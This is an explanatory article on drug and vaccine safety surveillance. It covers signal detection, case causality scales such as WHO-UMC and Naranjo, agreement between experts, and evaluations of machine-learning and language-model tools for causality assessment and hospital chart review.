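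Another flaw in the VSD's first sequential test was that its result depended on the size of increase the researchers had chosen to look for. If they expected 100 seizures and counted 120, a test for a 20% increase would point towards an increase, because that count is about 6.5 times as likely under a 20% increase as under none. A test for a doubling would point towards no increase, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200. The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this problem with maxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data and compares that estimate with no increase.

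Even with such methods, most of the VSD's early signals were false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines, each for five to seven possible harms, in a population of 9.2 million. Nine of the ten signals proved spurious. Causes included imprecise background rates, changes in coding, unsuitable comparison groups, miscoded diagnoses and chance. Yih and colleagues corrected some of these but expect others to recur in any system of this kind. They call chart review indispensable, along with scan statistics, which test whether events cluster in time after vaccination, and analyses that control for confounding.

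### A signal that held up: seizures after a combined vaccine

The signal that survived concerned MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The United States licensed it in September 2005, and the CDC's vaccine advisers at first preferred it to separate injections (CDC, 2025).

Doctors already knew that measles vaccines can cause febrile seizures, which are convulsions brought on by fever. The VSD researchers compared children who received the combined MMRV vaccine with children who received the measles-mumps-rubella and chickenpox vaccines as two injections, because a comparison with unvaccinated children would only have confirmed the known risk. Davis reports a seizure risk 1.98 times as high with MMRV (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), and the excess peaked 7 to 10 days after the injection.

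The first findings reached the advisers in February 2008. The researchers then repeated the work with twice as many children, as Klein and Fireman (2010) describe in *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. They compared 83,107 children aged 12 to 23 months who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received separate injections. Some analyses used chart review results to guard against miscoded seizures. Others compared each child with himself or herself at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between children, such as a family tendency to seizures.

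These analyses gave similar results. MMRV caused 4.3 extra febrile seizures per 10,000 doses, or one for every 2,300. Parents need this figure, and a disproportionality score can't provide it. The CDC eventually recommended separate injections for the first dose in children under 4, unless the parent preferred the combined vaccine.

Whether to keep offering that choice is a different question from whether the risk exists. In September 2025 the CDC's advisory committee, which had become controversial under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr, voted 8–3 to change the guidance that allowed MMRV under age 4. About 85% of US children were already receiving separate injections, according to Michigan Public's *CDC advisers vote to change guidance to MMRV vaccines* (2025).

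### A signal that faded: stroke after a COVID-19 booster

In late 2022 the VSD flagged ischaemic stroke, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply, among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer-BioNTech's bivalent COVID-19 booster. This updated vaccine targeted two versions of the virus. The CDC and FDA announced the signal on 13 January 2023, while the investigation was still under way, and cautioned that factors other than a vaccine often produce such signals (CDC, 2023).

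The system compared strokes in days 1–21 after the booster with strokes in days 22–42 among people who had all received it. This avoids comparing people who choose a booster with people who decline one, since the two groups may differ in health. But an unusually low stroke rate in the later period can produce the same result as a high rate in the earlier one.

Shimabukuro (2023), in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update*, presented the investigation to the CDC's advisers in April. To limit coding errors, the team's definition left out people with a record of an earlier stroke. It also moved the date of onset back if the patient had seen a doctor the day before with a symptom such as facial weakness. As data accumulated, the rate ratio fell from 1.92 to 1.26. The team also changed the comparison group and examined people who had received a flu vaccine on the same day:

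| Comparison in people aged 65 and over | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–21 against days 22–42 after the booster | 1.26 | 0.99–1.60 |
| Days 1–21 after the booster against eligible people without it | 1.01 | 0.86–1.19 |
| Days 1–21 against days 22–42, no flu vaccine the same day | 1.08 | 0.82–1.42 |
| Days 1–21 against days 22–42, high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine the same day | 1.59 | 0.99–2.61 |

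The ratio of 1.01 suggested that the original comparison was at fault, and further analyses found fewer strokes than expected in days 22–42. The result with the flu vaccine was less reassuring, although it was based on only 70 strokes. An adjuvanted vaccine contains an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and a high dose also strengthens it.

Chance was also a serious possibility, because the VSD was monitoring 23 outcomes for two boosters in several age groups, and only this one produced a signal.

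Meanwhile, CDC staff read the reports in VAERS. Of 252 preliminary reports of ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack, in which the symptoms soon pass, chart review had confirmed 149. Another 60 were not ischaemic strokes, 9 were excluded, and 34 were awaiting review. The confirmed cases began a median of 13 days after vaccination, and every patient had at least one risk factor, most often high blood pressure. These risk factors don't rule out a role for the vaccine, because most people in a group with a median age of 72 would have at least one anyway.

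VAERS also contained 51 confirmed reports of strokes and transient ischemic attacks within three weeks of the Pfizer booster in people aged 65 and over. About 5,000 would be expected in the vaccinated group over that period even if the vaccine had no effect. The gap mainly reflects how few strokes are reported, so it can't rule out a modest increase.

By October the CDC could compare seven analyses, which Shimabukuro (2023) summarised for the advisers in *Update on COVID-19 and influenza vaccine safety*. Studies from France, England and Israel found no increased risk. In *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration*, Gorenflo, Davis and colleagues (2023) used US health records and found that stroke risk after the Pfizer booster was similar to that after Moderna's bivalent booster and lower than after the older boosters. A Kaiser Permanente study in Southern California,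 later published as *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, found some increases in people aged 12 to 64, but they were no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only strokes confirmed by chart review.

An FDA analysis of Medicare claims was the main exception. It found more strokes 22–42 days after the Pfizer booster in people who had received a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day, and a small increase after those flu vaccines alone. The English study found no such increase with a same-day flu vaccine, but nobody in it had received the high-dose version.

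FDA (2023) had concluded in May that the evidence did not support a safety problem. In October, Shimabukuro concluded more cautiously that the data did not provide "clear and consistent evidence" of one. Seasonal changes in stroke and an unusual winter of respiratory illness may have affected some results, and the studies weren't designed to account for any strokes the vaccine prevented in later weeks. The CDC kept its recommendation for the booster and planned further analyses of the flu vaccine question. The evidence against a large effect of the booster alone is good, but a small effect of the booster and flu vaccine together is harder to exclude.

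### What review does to the numbers

The European Medicines Agency publishes how many signals remain after review. In 2025 its staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail. Of these, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, and most of the rest came from the scientific literature.

| Result of the agency's review, 2025 | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
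| Kept under monitoring | 99 | 8.2% |
| Review still under way | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

Of the 60 confirmed signals the committee assessed that year, 27 came from member states, which do their own screening, so dividing 60 by 1,201 would not give the share of signals that were confirmed. Reviewers also close a signal when the product information already covers the reaction or when there is too little evidence to go further, so the 2.7% isn't the share of signals that were true.

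Of the committee's 60 signals, 26 led to a recommendation to change the information for patients and doctors, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral, which is a formal review of the product. Two-thirds of the 39 finished assessments led to a recommended change in the information, so the signals that reach the committee are very different from those on the first list.

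Companies' signals fared worse. Under a pilot scheme between February 2018 and December 2025, they sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

None of these figures measures how many real harms the reviewers dismissed. To find out, the agency would have to follow up a sample of the 894 closed signals and see which later proved correct.

### What newer methods add

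Trained models can speed up several of the steps above. Algarvio and colleagues cite a model that read free-text hospital reports, improved detection of allergic reactions by 24%, and reduced the need for manual review by 64%. The European agency is running pilots on literature review and automatic judgement of cases.

Models can also dismiss false-positive signals. One CIOMS use case does this with a conditional inference tree, which repeatedly splits reports into groups by the features most strongly associated with the event. The method selects comparison reports automatically. This could remove much of the confounding by indication that remains when a medicine is compared with all others, but it also makes the choice of comparison group, which decided the MMRV investigation, harder for the reviewer to see.

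Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro (2025), in *Beyond black boxes*, warn that most current models learn associations and may amplify biases in the reports. If patients on drug A usually also take drug B, and B causes an adverse event, a model may accurately predict the event from A even though A doesn't cause it. Displaying the features that most influenced the prediction doesn't solve this, because it only shows what the model used. If a model flags a medicine for liver injury without a usable reason, experts still have to investigate by hand.

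Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened without the medicine. The analyst must state in advance which factors influence which others, and the result can be wrong if an important factor is missing from the data. Researchers also have few collections of signals with known answers for testing these methods.

Ferreira-da-Silva and colleagues propose automatic plausibility checks, then structured expert review, then formal regulatory or clinical assessment. They would act on an AI-generated signal only if other evidence supported it, such as a dose–response relationship or the same finding in independent data. Software could run many of those comparisons overnight. In the stroke investigation, though, the comparisons produced different results, and the experts had to work out which results to trust.

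## Judging whether a medicine caused one patient's event

A signal concerns many reports, but reviewers also have to judge individual reports. In a causality assessment, an expert judges how likely it is that a medicine caused the event in a particular patient. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre explains in *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* why firm answers are rare. Adverse reactions seldom look different from ordinary illness, usually no test can identify the medicine as the cause, and doctors can rarely justify giving the medicine again to see what happens.

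### The evidence in a single report

Suppose a pharmacist reports that a 72-year-old woman started hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, for high blood pressure. A month earlier, her sodium level was 139 mmol/L (135 to 145 is normal). She had also taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for three years. Two weeks after starting the diuretic, she became confused, and a blood test found a sodium level of 121. Her doctor stopped the diuretic, and after five days her sodium was 137.

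The assessor first checks the timing. The illness must start after the first dose, and the delay must fit how the medicine could cause it. Two weeks is a reasonable delay for low sodium caused by a diuretic, but far too short for a tumour.

Reviewers next check what happened after the patient stopped the medicine, a step specialists call dechallenge. This woman recovered, which is evidence that the diuretic was the cause, though the evidence would be weaker if the doctor had also given her a salt solution. When a patient doesn't recover, that proves little, because a medicine can do permanent damage.

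An event that returns when the patient takes the medicine again, called a positive rechallenge, is stronger evidence because a coincidence would have to occur twice. Such evidence is scarce. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a positive rechallenge in 6,228 (0.4%) of 1,484,350 FAERS cases from 2024.

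The result often depends on whether something else could have caused the event. Sertraline can also lower sodium, but this patient's level was normal after nearly three years on it, so it probably didn't cause the fall by itself, though it may have acted together with the diuretic. The assessor also considers the dose, since a reaction that worsens at a higher dose suggests that the medicine is causing it. The assessor considers pharmacology too, and this diuretic makes the kidneys excrete sodium.

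This judgment depends on what the reporter wrote down. If the report said only "confused, low salt, on water tablets", the assessor would have to ask the reporter for the dates, the test results and the patient's other medicines.

### The WHO-UMC categories

Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, divide the methods for combining this evidence into expert judgement, algorithms that follow fixed questions, and calculations of probability. The WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala centre developed with national drug-safety centres, guides expert judgement with six categories:

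| Category | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to stopping; no other explanation; a specific, recognisable event; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to stopping; other causes unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could also explain the event, or information about stopping is missing or unclear |
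| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is examining them |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

Most reports are rated "possible" or "probable", so the assessor usually starts with one of these categories and checks whether the report meets its criteria. If the evidence seems stronger or weaker, the assessor tries the next category up or down.

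"Certain" is deliberately hard to reach. An ordinary headache isn't specific enough to qualify, even if it comes back every time the patient takes the medicine. The system gives little weight to whether anyone has reported the reaction before, because national centres are looking for reactions nobody knows about yet.

### The Naranjo score

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. The points below come from the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, and the last column shows the invented patient's score.

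| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | This case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event start after the patient took the medicine? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping it or receiving an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did the event return when the patient took it again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
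| 5. Could other causes have produced the event on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 6. Did the event return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did a test find a toxic concentration of the medicine? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was the event worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar medicine before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
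| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | | **7** |

A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. This case falls in the probable range. According to LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from medicines, Naranjo's group also designed the scale for controlled trials. That would explain the placebo question, which seems odd for a report from a pharmacy.

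The result can change with one fact:

| Change to the report | Naranjo result | WHO-UMC category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7, probable | Probable |
| The earlier sodium test is missing | 4, possible, or 5, probable | Possible |
| The outcome after stopping is missing | 6, probable | Possible |
| Her sodium fell again when she restarted the diuretic | 9, definite | Certain or probable |
| Her sodium was already 121 before the first dose | 1, possible | Unlikely |

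Without the earlier test, an assessor who answers "yes" to question 5 because sertraline can lower sodium gets a total of 4. An assessor who answers "don't know" gets 5, which puts the same report in a higher category. Under the WHO-UMC system, assessors may similarly disagree on whether low sodium is specific enough for the rechallenge case to be rated "certain".

The last row shows a weakness of the Naranjo scale. The patient's sodium was already low before she took the diuretic, so the drug could not have caused it, but she still gets points for earlier reports of the reaction, for her recovery and for the blood test. An assessor who only adds up the points would rate the reaction as "possible".

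### How far experts agree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's κ measures how much two sets of ratings agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two assessors each call 80% of cases "possible" and 20% "probable" at random, they will agree on 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Fleiss' κ compares more than two sets of ratings.

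In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo and colleagues (1981) had two physicians and four pharmacists assess 63 suspected reactions without the paper's scale, a set of fixed questions. Their agreement ranged from 38% to 63%, and κ from 0.21 to 0.40. With the scale, κ rose to 0.69–0.86, according to Medical Algorithms' *Adverse drug reaction probability scale*. The fixed questions made the assessors more consistent, but could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

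Agreement was much worse in a French study. Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007), in *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, asked five senior experts to estimate the probability that the medicine caused the event in each of 31 drug-event pairs. The researchers sorted the estimates into seven levels, and κ was only 0.05. The method was strict, since estimates of 0.75 and 0.76 fell in different levels and counted as a disagreement. In an earlier study by the same group, five experts assessed 150 pairs with a κ of 0.20 and agreed least on the middle levels.

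Arimone's experts also disagreed about the evidence itself. Agreement (κ) was lowest, at 0.09, on whether the patient had risk factors for the event. It was highest, at 0.64, on a criterion that covered reactions at the site where the patient applied the drug, toxic blood levels and validated tests. On the other five criteria it ranged from 0.12 to 0.38. Using a shared formula to weigh the answers can't remove disagreement about the answers themselves, and Arimone and colleagues advise giving less weight to the criteria on which experts agree least.

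Experts can agree much more closely after preparation. In the study by Ha and colleagues, three experts first rated 46 drug-event pairs and missed the team's target for agreement. After discussing their differences, they reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.641 on 42 new pairs, then 0.762 on the 337 in the main study. These reports were also easier to judge than many, because the team selected only cases with start and end dates for every medicine. The experts rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", which is often a simpler decision than choosing between "possible" and "probable".

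### What an accuracy figure means

Nobody knows the true cause in most of these cases, so developers score an AI by how often it agrees with experts. Suppose an expert judges 80 of 100 reports correctly. A program that is always right will score 80%, while one that copies all of the expert's answers, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

Adding experts can make a judgment more accurate. If three experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. But experts who trained together or read the same incomplete report don't make independent mistakes. Discussion makes experts agree more, but they may be agreeing out of a shared habit rather than because they found the right answer.

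If an AI is described as "80% accurate" at causality assessment, it therefore agreed with particular experts on 80% of particular cases. To interpret that figure, readers need to know how well the experts agreed with each other on those cases, and how often a program would match them by always giving the most common answer. For the 337 pairs, always answering "unlikely" would have been 61% accurate.

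### A network that predicts one expert's opinion

Research on automated causality assessment is growing. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026), a plan for a review of the field, reports that a preliminary search found 760 records, of which 196 were kept for full reading. Routine use is less common, but the Porto Pharmacovigilance Centre in Portugal has used an automated system since 2018.

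The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each factor affects the next. An expert chose the structure, which includes the suspected drug, the features of the reaction, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the medicine. The developers calculated the probabilities from 593 complete reports that the centre's expert had already assessed.

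Algarvio and colleagues illustrate it with a 50-year-old man who developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and recovered within a day, after stopping it and taking a steroid. He was also taking paracetamol. The network gave an 83.15% probability that the expert would call the reaction "probable". This figure is a prediction of the expert's opinion, not the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives.

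The developers also used the centre's expert judgements as the reference standard for testing the network, on 466 reports from 2014 and 1,041 from 2015. The network identified more than 80% of the cases in the higher categories but performed poorly on the lower ones. Its "definitive" ratings matched the expert judgement 71.4% of the time, and its "probable" ratings 87.3%.

Algarvio and colleagues, some of whom work at the centre, say that the network's errors were all cautious, each one level below the expert's choice. This is hard to reconcile with the 71.4%. If the network wrongly chose the top category in more than a quarter of those cases, those errors must have been above the expert's choice.

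The time saved is also uncertain. Algarvio and colleagues report a reduction from days to hours, but in the developers' test the median time fell from 8 days to 4 days.

The centre treats the results as preliminary and does not regard the network as a replacement for its experts. But it also uses the network when experts are unavailable, and Algarvio and colleagues don't say whether someone later checks each result. They acknowledge that the network may repeat the original expert's biases and that nobody has updated it since 2018. It has therefore not been trained on the reports that followed COVID-19 vaccination, many of which came from patients rather than health professionals. More data would not remove the risk of repeating human biases. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Facilitate Individual Case Causality Assessment* describes a company's network built from 50,000 annotated reports, but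 those annotations also depend on how the company judged its cases.

### Language models and the middle category

Ha and colleagues tested four language models with the WHO-UMC categories: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They selected 50 FAERS cases with 2 to 11 suspected drugs, then added five with a "certain" reaction because the first sample contained none. The 55 cases produced the 337 pairs. The three experts worked independently, and their majority view became the reference standard, with a fourth expert to settle cases without a majority.

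The team tried six wordings of the instructions and ran each combination five times. Nobody corrected the models' answers before scoring. Accuracy ranged from 58.3%, slightly worse than always answering "unlikely", to 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a Cohen's κ of 0.640 against the experts. The other three models' best results were between 66% and 70%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well except in one category:

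| Experts' category | Drug-event pairs | Model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92.0% |
| Probable | 87 | 79.1% |
| Possible | 39 | 27.7% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 90.5% |

The remaining pair was unassessable, and the model classified it correctly in all five runs. Of the assessments that experts called "possible", the model called 40.5% "unlikely" and 31.8% "probable". It also overused "certain", and was wrong about 30% of the time when it chose that category.

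Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort reports and having experts carefully review those labelled "possible". But the model gave another label to 72% of the pairs the experts considered possible, including some it labelled "unlikely". A centre that reviewed only the reports labelled "possible" would miss most of these pairs, so it would also need to check samples of the other reports.

The models gave fairly consistent answers across the five runs, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.730 to 0.915. Ha and colleagues compare this with the agreement of 0.762 between their experts, but the models' figure measures how consistently each model repeats its own answers, even if those answers are wrong.

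The study's test was easier than real assessment in some ways, because the team arranged the data in a standard format, while assessors often have to find the facts in a narrative. The study also had a larger share of cases with many medicines than FAERS usually does, so overall accuracy could differ in routine work.

### MARCA and the question of other causes

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a newer system that divides the task among four agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tools. One searches the medical literature, another checks whether the product label lists the event, and a third decides whether the event is an observable sign or a symptom that only the patient can feel. The fourth writes an assessment based on the case details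 and a summary of the literature.

A junior human assessor, not MARCA, assigned the Naranjo scores by reading the agents' explanations and choosing the points for each question. The reference standard also began with a junior assessor's scores, which a senior expert reviewed and reconciled. If the same junior assessor scored both sets, as the paper's wording suggests, some of the agreement reflects that person's consistency. Having different people score the two sets without seeing each other's work would have been a stronger test.

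The study covered 215 FAERS reports and 1,562 drug-event pairs, although 371 of the pairs came from one report. MARCA's final category matched the experts' for 79.4% of pairs (κ = 0.587). Always answering "doubtful" would have matched 55.5%. Most errors were between the two lowest categories. MARCA rated 195 pairs doubtful that the experts had rated possible, and 100 pairs possible that the experts had rated doubtful. Only ten reactions were probable and none were definite, so the study provides very little evidence about strong cases.

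The high agreement on individual questions mostly reflects missing information. Agreement was 100% for questions 4 and 6 to 9 because the reports lacked the information to answer them, so every pair scored zero on all five. On question 2, about timing, agreement was 96.8%, mostly because both sides gave zero when dates were missing. Advisers from the drug company GSK, who helped to set the study's targets, reasoned that an event that began before the medicine would not be a suspected reaction. If the assessors had therefore given 2 points for timing, nearly all of the 867 "doubtful" pairs would have become "possible".

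Question 10 asks whether objective evidence confirmed the event, but the third agent checks only the type of event. It would classify liver failure as an observable sign even if the report contained no test results. The 96.8% agreement on this question therefore doesn't show that MARCA can find confirming evidence.

Question 5, on other possible causes, was the hardest to judge. Agreement was 85.4%, but κ was only 0.269. MARCA's score was lower than the experts' for 205 pairs and higher for 23, so where they differed, the assessor usually gave more weight to other causes after reading the agents' explanations. Lopez and colleagues can't tell whether the agents found causes that the experts missed or suggested causes with little support.

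The team also tested whether giving MARCA examples of expert scoring would improve its agreement with the experts, using 60 pairs on which they had disagreed. Agreement rose from 65.0% to 83.3% on question 5 and from 18.3% to 100% on question 10. The examples came from other cases in the same evaluation set, so they could have taught the system these particular experts' habits. The researchers could not trace the saved scores to the original runs, and they describe the result as exploratory.

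Earlier systems had lower agreement, but they assessed different cases. Lopez and colleagues cite 63.3% agreement for a medical language model tested on 150 reports in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*. In later work on 723 reports, GPT-5.2's agreement rose from 45.0% to 72.0% after researchers tuned the setting that controls how random its answers are. Because one setting made such a large difference, a centre would have to test the exact configuration it plans to use on its own reports, with experts who have not seen the model's answers.

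## Confirming harm flagged in hospital records

People who assess voluntary reports often have to ask the reporter for a missing date or test result. A hospital record usually contains these facts, but they may be scattered across hundreds of entries by dozens of people. The chart reviewer has to find the entries relevant to the flag, then judge whether they describe real harm and whether care caused it.

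### The trigger-tool method

A trigger is a clue in the record that harm may have occurred, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, screened charts for 18 such clues, which took a lot of staff time. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, developed the quicker Global Trigger Tool. It has 53 triggers in six modules, and hospitals can skip the modules they don't need.

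*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviews 100 studies from 37 countries. All of them used two stages of review, typically by a nurse and then a physician. In the original method, the nurse also looks for the triggers by hand, but software can now do that.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a hip replacement on Monday. Her haemoglobin is 128 g/L before the operation and 89 on Wednesday, a fall of 30%. The software flags her record because the fall is greater than 25%.

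The first reader starts with Wednesday's entries, then reads those before and after. The operation note describes ordinary blood loss. On Tuesday night a nurse recorded black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, and the drug chart lists an anti-inflammatory painkiller and a blood thinner. On Wednesday afternoon a doctor found a bleeding stomach ulcer and ordered two units of blood. The reader records the dates and relevant passages, then sends the case on. If the record had shown only the expected blood loss from surgery and no treatment for it, the reader could have closed the case.

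The physician decides whether harm occurred, how severe it was and whether care caused it. This patient was harmed because she bled and needed a transfusion. The Global Trigger Tool grades severity from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death, and the patient's grade depends on whether the bleeding prolonged her stay or endangered her life. To judge the cause, the physician considers timing and other explanations, much as an assessor does with a causality scale. An ulcer that was already bleeding when she arrived would not count, but bleeding caused by the two medicines would, even if both prescriptions were correct, because the tool measures harm rather than error.

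Four in five of the studies that reported a time limit for reading a record set it at 20 minutes. Nobody can read a long record in that time, so the first reader moves from trigger to trigger and may miss harm that left no trigger. *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, a paper from December 2025, reports that a fuller search takes an average of 60 to 90 minutes per patient.

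In 72% of the studies that Gutiérrez-Mendoza's team reviewed, a physician confirmed the events independently of the first reviewer, but six studies had only one reviewer because of limited resources.

In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) asked physicians reviewing records for missed diagnoses whether emergency staff could have made a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence they had, regardless of harm to the patient. Reviewers had to set aside what the later notes revealed, which is difficult after reading them.

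### How the chart exposes a false flag

Many false alerts concern a condition the patient already had on arrival. In *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (2025), Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 40 Stanford patients with a central line, a tube in a large vein that can let bacteria into the blood. The model received the blood culture results and the last two progress notes. It wrongly attributed 13 infections to the line. Four of these were already present on admission, and in four others a culture from elsewhere in the body pointed to a different source.

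A reviewer can catch the first mistake by checking the admission note and the date of the first positive culture, and the second by checking the other cultures. When the researchers added the missing facts, the model corrected 10 of the 11 answers that the gaps had affected, and its specificity rose from 35% to 75%.

A record that contains both an operation and an infection can also be misleading, because the surgeon may have operated to remove a pacemaker that was already infected. In *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026) studied infections of implanted heart devices in US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They attributed an infection to the procedure if it began within 90 days and was not already present. GPT-4o recognised all 50 infections in their sample, but correctly attributed only 39 of the 46 that met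 this definition. Most of its mistakes involved dates. A reviewer can find such mistakes by listing the procedure, the first symptom, the first culture and the first treatment in date order.

Copied text creates a similar problem. Doctors often start a note by copying the previous day's, so "wound red, draining pus" may keep appearing for a week after the wound has healed. Software that counts mentions may treat each copy as new evidence. The reviewer looks for where the sentence first appeared and compares later copies with newly recorded entries, such as temperatures, wound charts and antibiotic orders.

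A note can also mention harm that did not happen or that happened long ago, as in "no sign of infection" or "blood clot in 2019". Reviewers can usually reject these flags by reading the whole sentence. Flags are harder to reject when the words suggest harm without naming it. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026), Miranti, Keyes and colleagues examined 50 false flags from a Stanford program that used GPT-4o mini to look for infected surgical wounds. The program mistook harmless collections of fluid for infection. It also misread "discharge" and "output", even where the notes described the fluid as bloody or watery. Other false flags were for patients who had the operation to treat an existing infection.

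That program read only notes. A reviewer can also check whether the laboratory grew bacteria from the fluid, what a scan showed and whether the patient received antibiotics.

Billing codes are another source of false flags. Hospital coders assign them mainly for payment, and safety agencies reuse them to count harm. *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), combines several coded measures, including pressure ulcers, fractures from falls in hospital and kidney injury that requires dialysis after surgery. To confirm a kidney injury code, a reviewer looks in the patient's record for the dialysis sessions, then for kidney tests from before the operation. If the record shows no dialysis, the code is probably wrong. If the patient was already on dialysis before surgery, the code describes a real illness that the operation did not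 cause.

Marks and colleagues found that 3 of 100 supposed transfers to intensive care were coding mistakes. *Validity of diagnostic codes used to ascertain maternal injuries during pregnancy*, a 2025 chart review at one US hospital, confirmed an injury in 71% of records with any injury code. The share rose to 100% when reviewers counted only cause-of-injury codes from hospital stays or emergency visits. The study covered injuries of any origin, so it does not show how well codes identify harm from care.

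A bad sample can set off a laboratory trigger. If a nurse draws blood from an arm that is receiving fluid through a drip, the fluid dilutes the sample and the haemoglobin level appears to fall sharply. A normal repeat test an hour later, steady blood pressure and no transfusion all indicate a false result. Blood cultures can pick up bacteria from the skin, so the reviewer checks whether a second culture grew the same organism and whether the patient had a fever.

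Whether a temperature counts as a fever may depend on the purpose of the review. In one of the Stanford central-line cases, GPT-4 Turbo classified a temperature of 37.8°C and a fast pulse as signs of real infection. The infection specialists rejected the case because it did not meet the national surveillance definition. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues accept that some of the model's wrong answers were clinically reasonable. Hospitals need the formal definition to compare themselves with one another, but a doctor may not need it to investigate what happened to one patient.

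Such definitions can be misapplied even when the data are complete. In *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 Thinking on 70 invented cases with complete, well-organised data. Its accuracy varied with the instructions and was as low as 78.6%.

### How many flags the chart confirms

The Global Trigger Tool had an average positive predictive value of 54.5% in the review by Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues. Only 10 of the 75 studies that used the tool reported a positive predictive value, and the review took a simple average, so a small study counted as much as a large one. An earlier review of eight studies found a value of 30.4%.

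Depending on the trigger, reviewers confirmed harm in 0% to 100% of cases. Among older surgical patients, they confirmed it for 95% of large falls in haemoglobin, 81% of transfusions and 42% of admissions to intensive care. Some intensive care admissions are planned, which may explain part of the difference. In *Adverse events in the neonatal intensive care unit identified by triggers*, a 2025 study of 120 records, reviewers confirmed harm for 100% of hospital infections, but this figure is uninformative because the infection is itself the harm. The sedative phenobarbital was a trigger in seven records, none of which contained an adverse event.

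Triggers for missed diagnoses generally do worse. AHRQ's patient-safety site, PSNet, summarises a 2025 study that applied rule-based triggers to 8.7 million VA emergency visits. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* gives the results for each trigger, and the table compares several of these triggers with the other systems.

| Reason for the flag | Flags confirmed | Source |
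|---|---|---|
| Abnormal test result without follow-up | 52.4% | HealthDay |
| Possible missed stroke | 47.0% | HealthDay |
| High-risk abdominal pain | 25.8% | HealthDay |
| Unexpected return to the emergency department | 11.0% | HealthDay |
| Return and admission within 72 hours | 11.0% | Marks and colleagues |
| Move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 18.6% | Marks and colleagues |
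| Heart-device infection, flagged by a trained model | 74.0% | Basnet and colleagues |
| Surgical infection, flagged by a language model | 8.5% | Miranti and colleagues |

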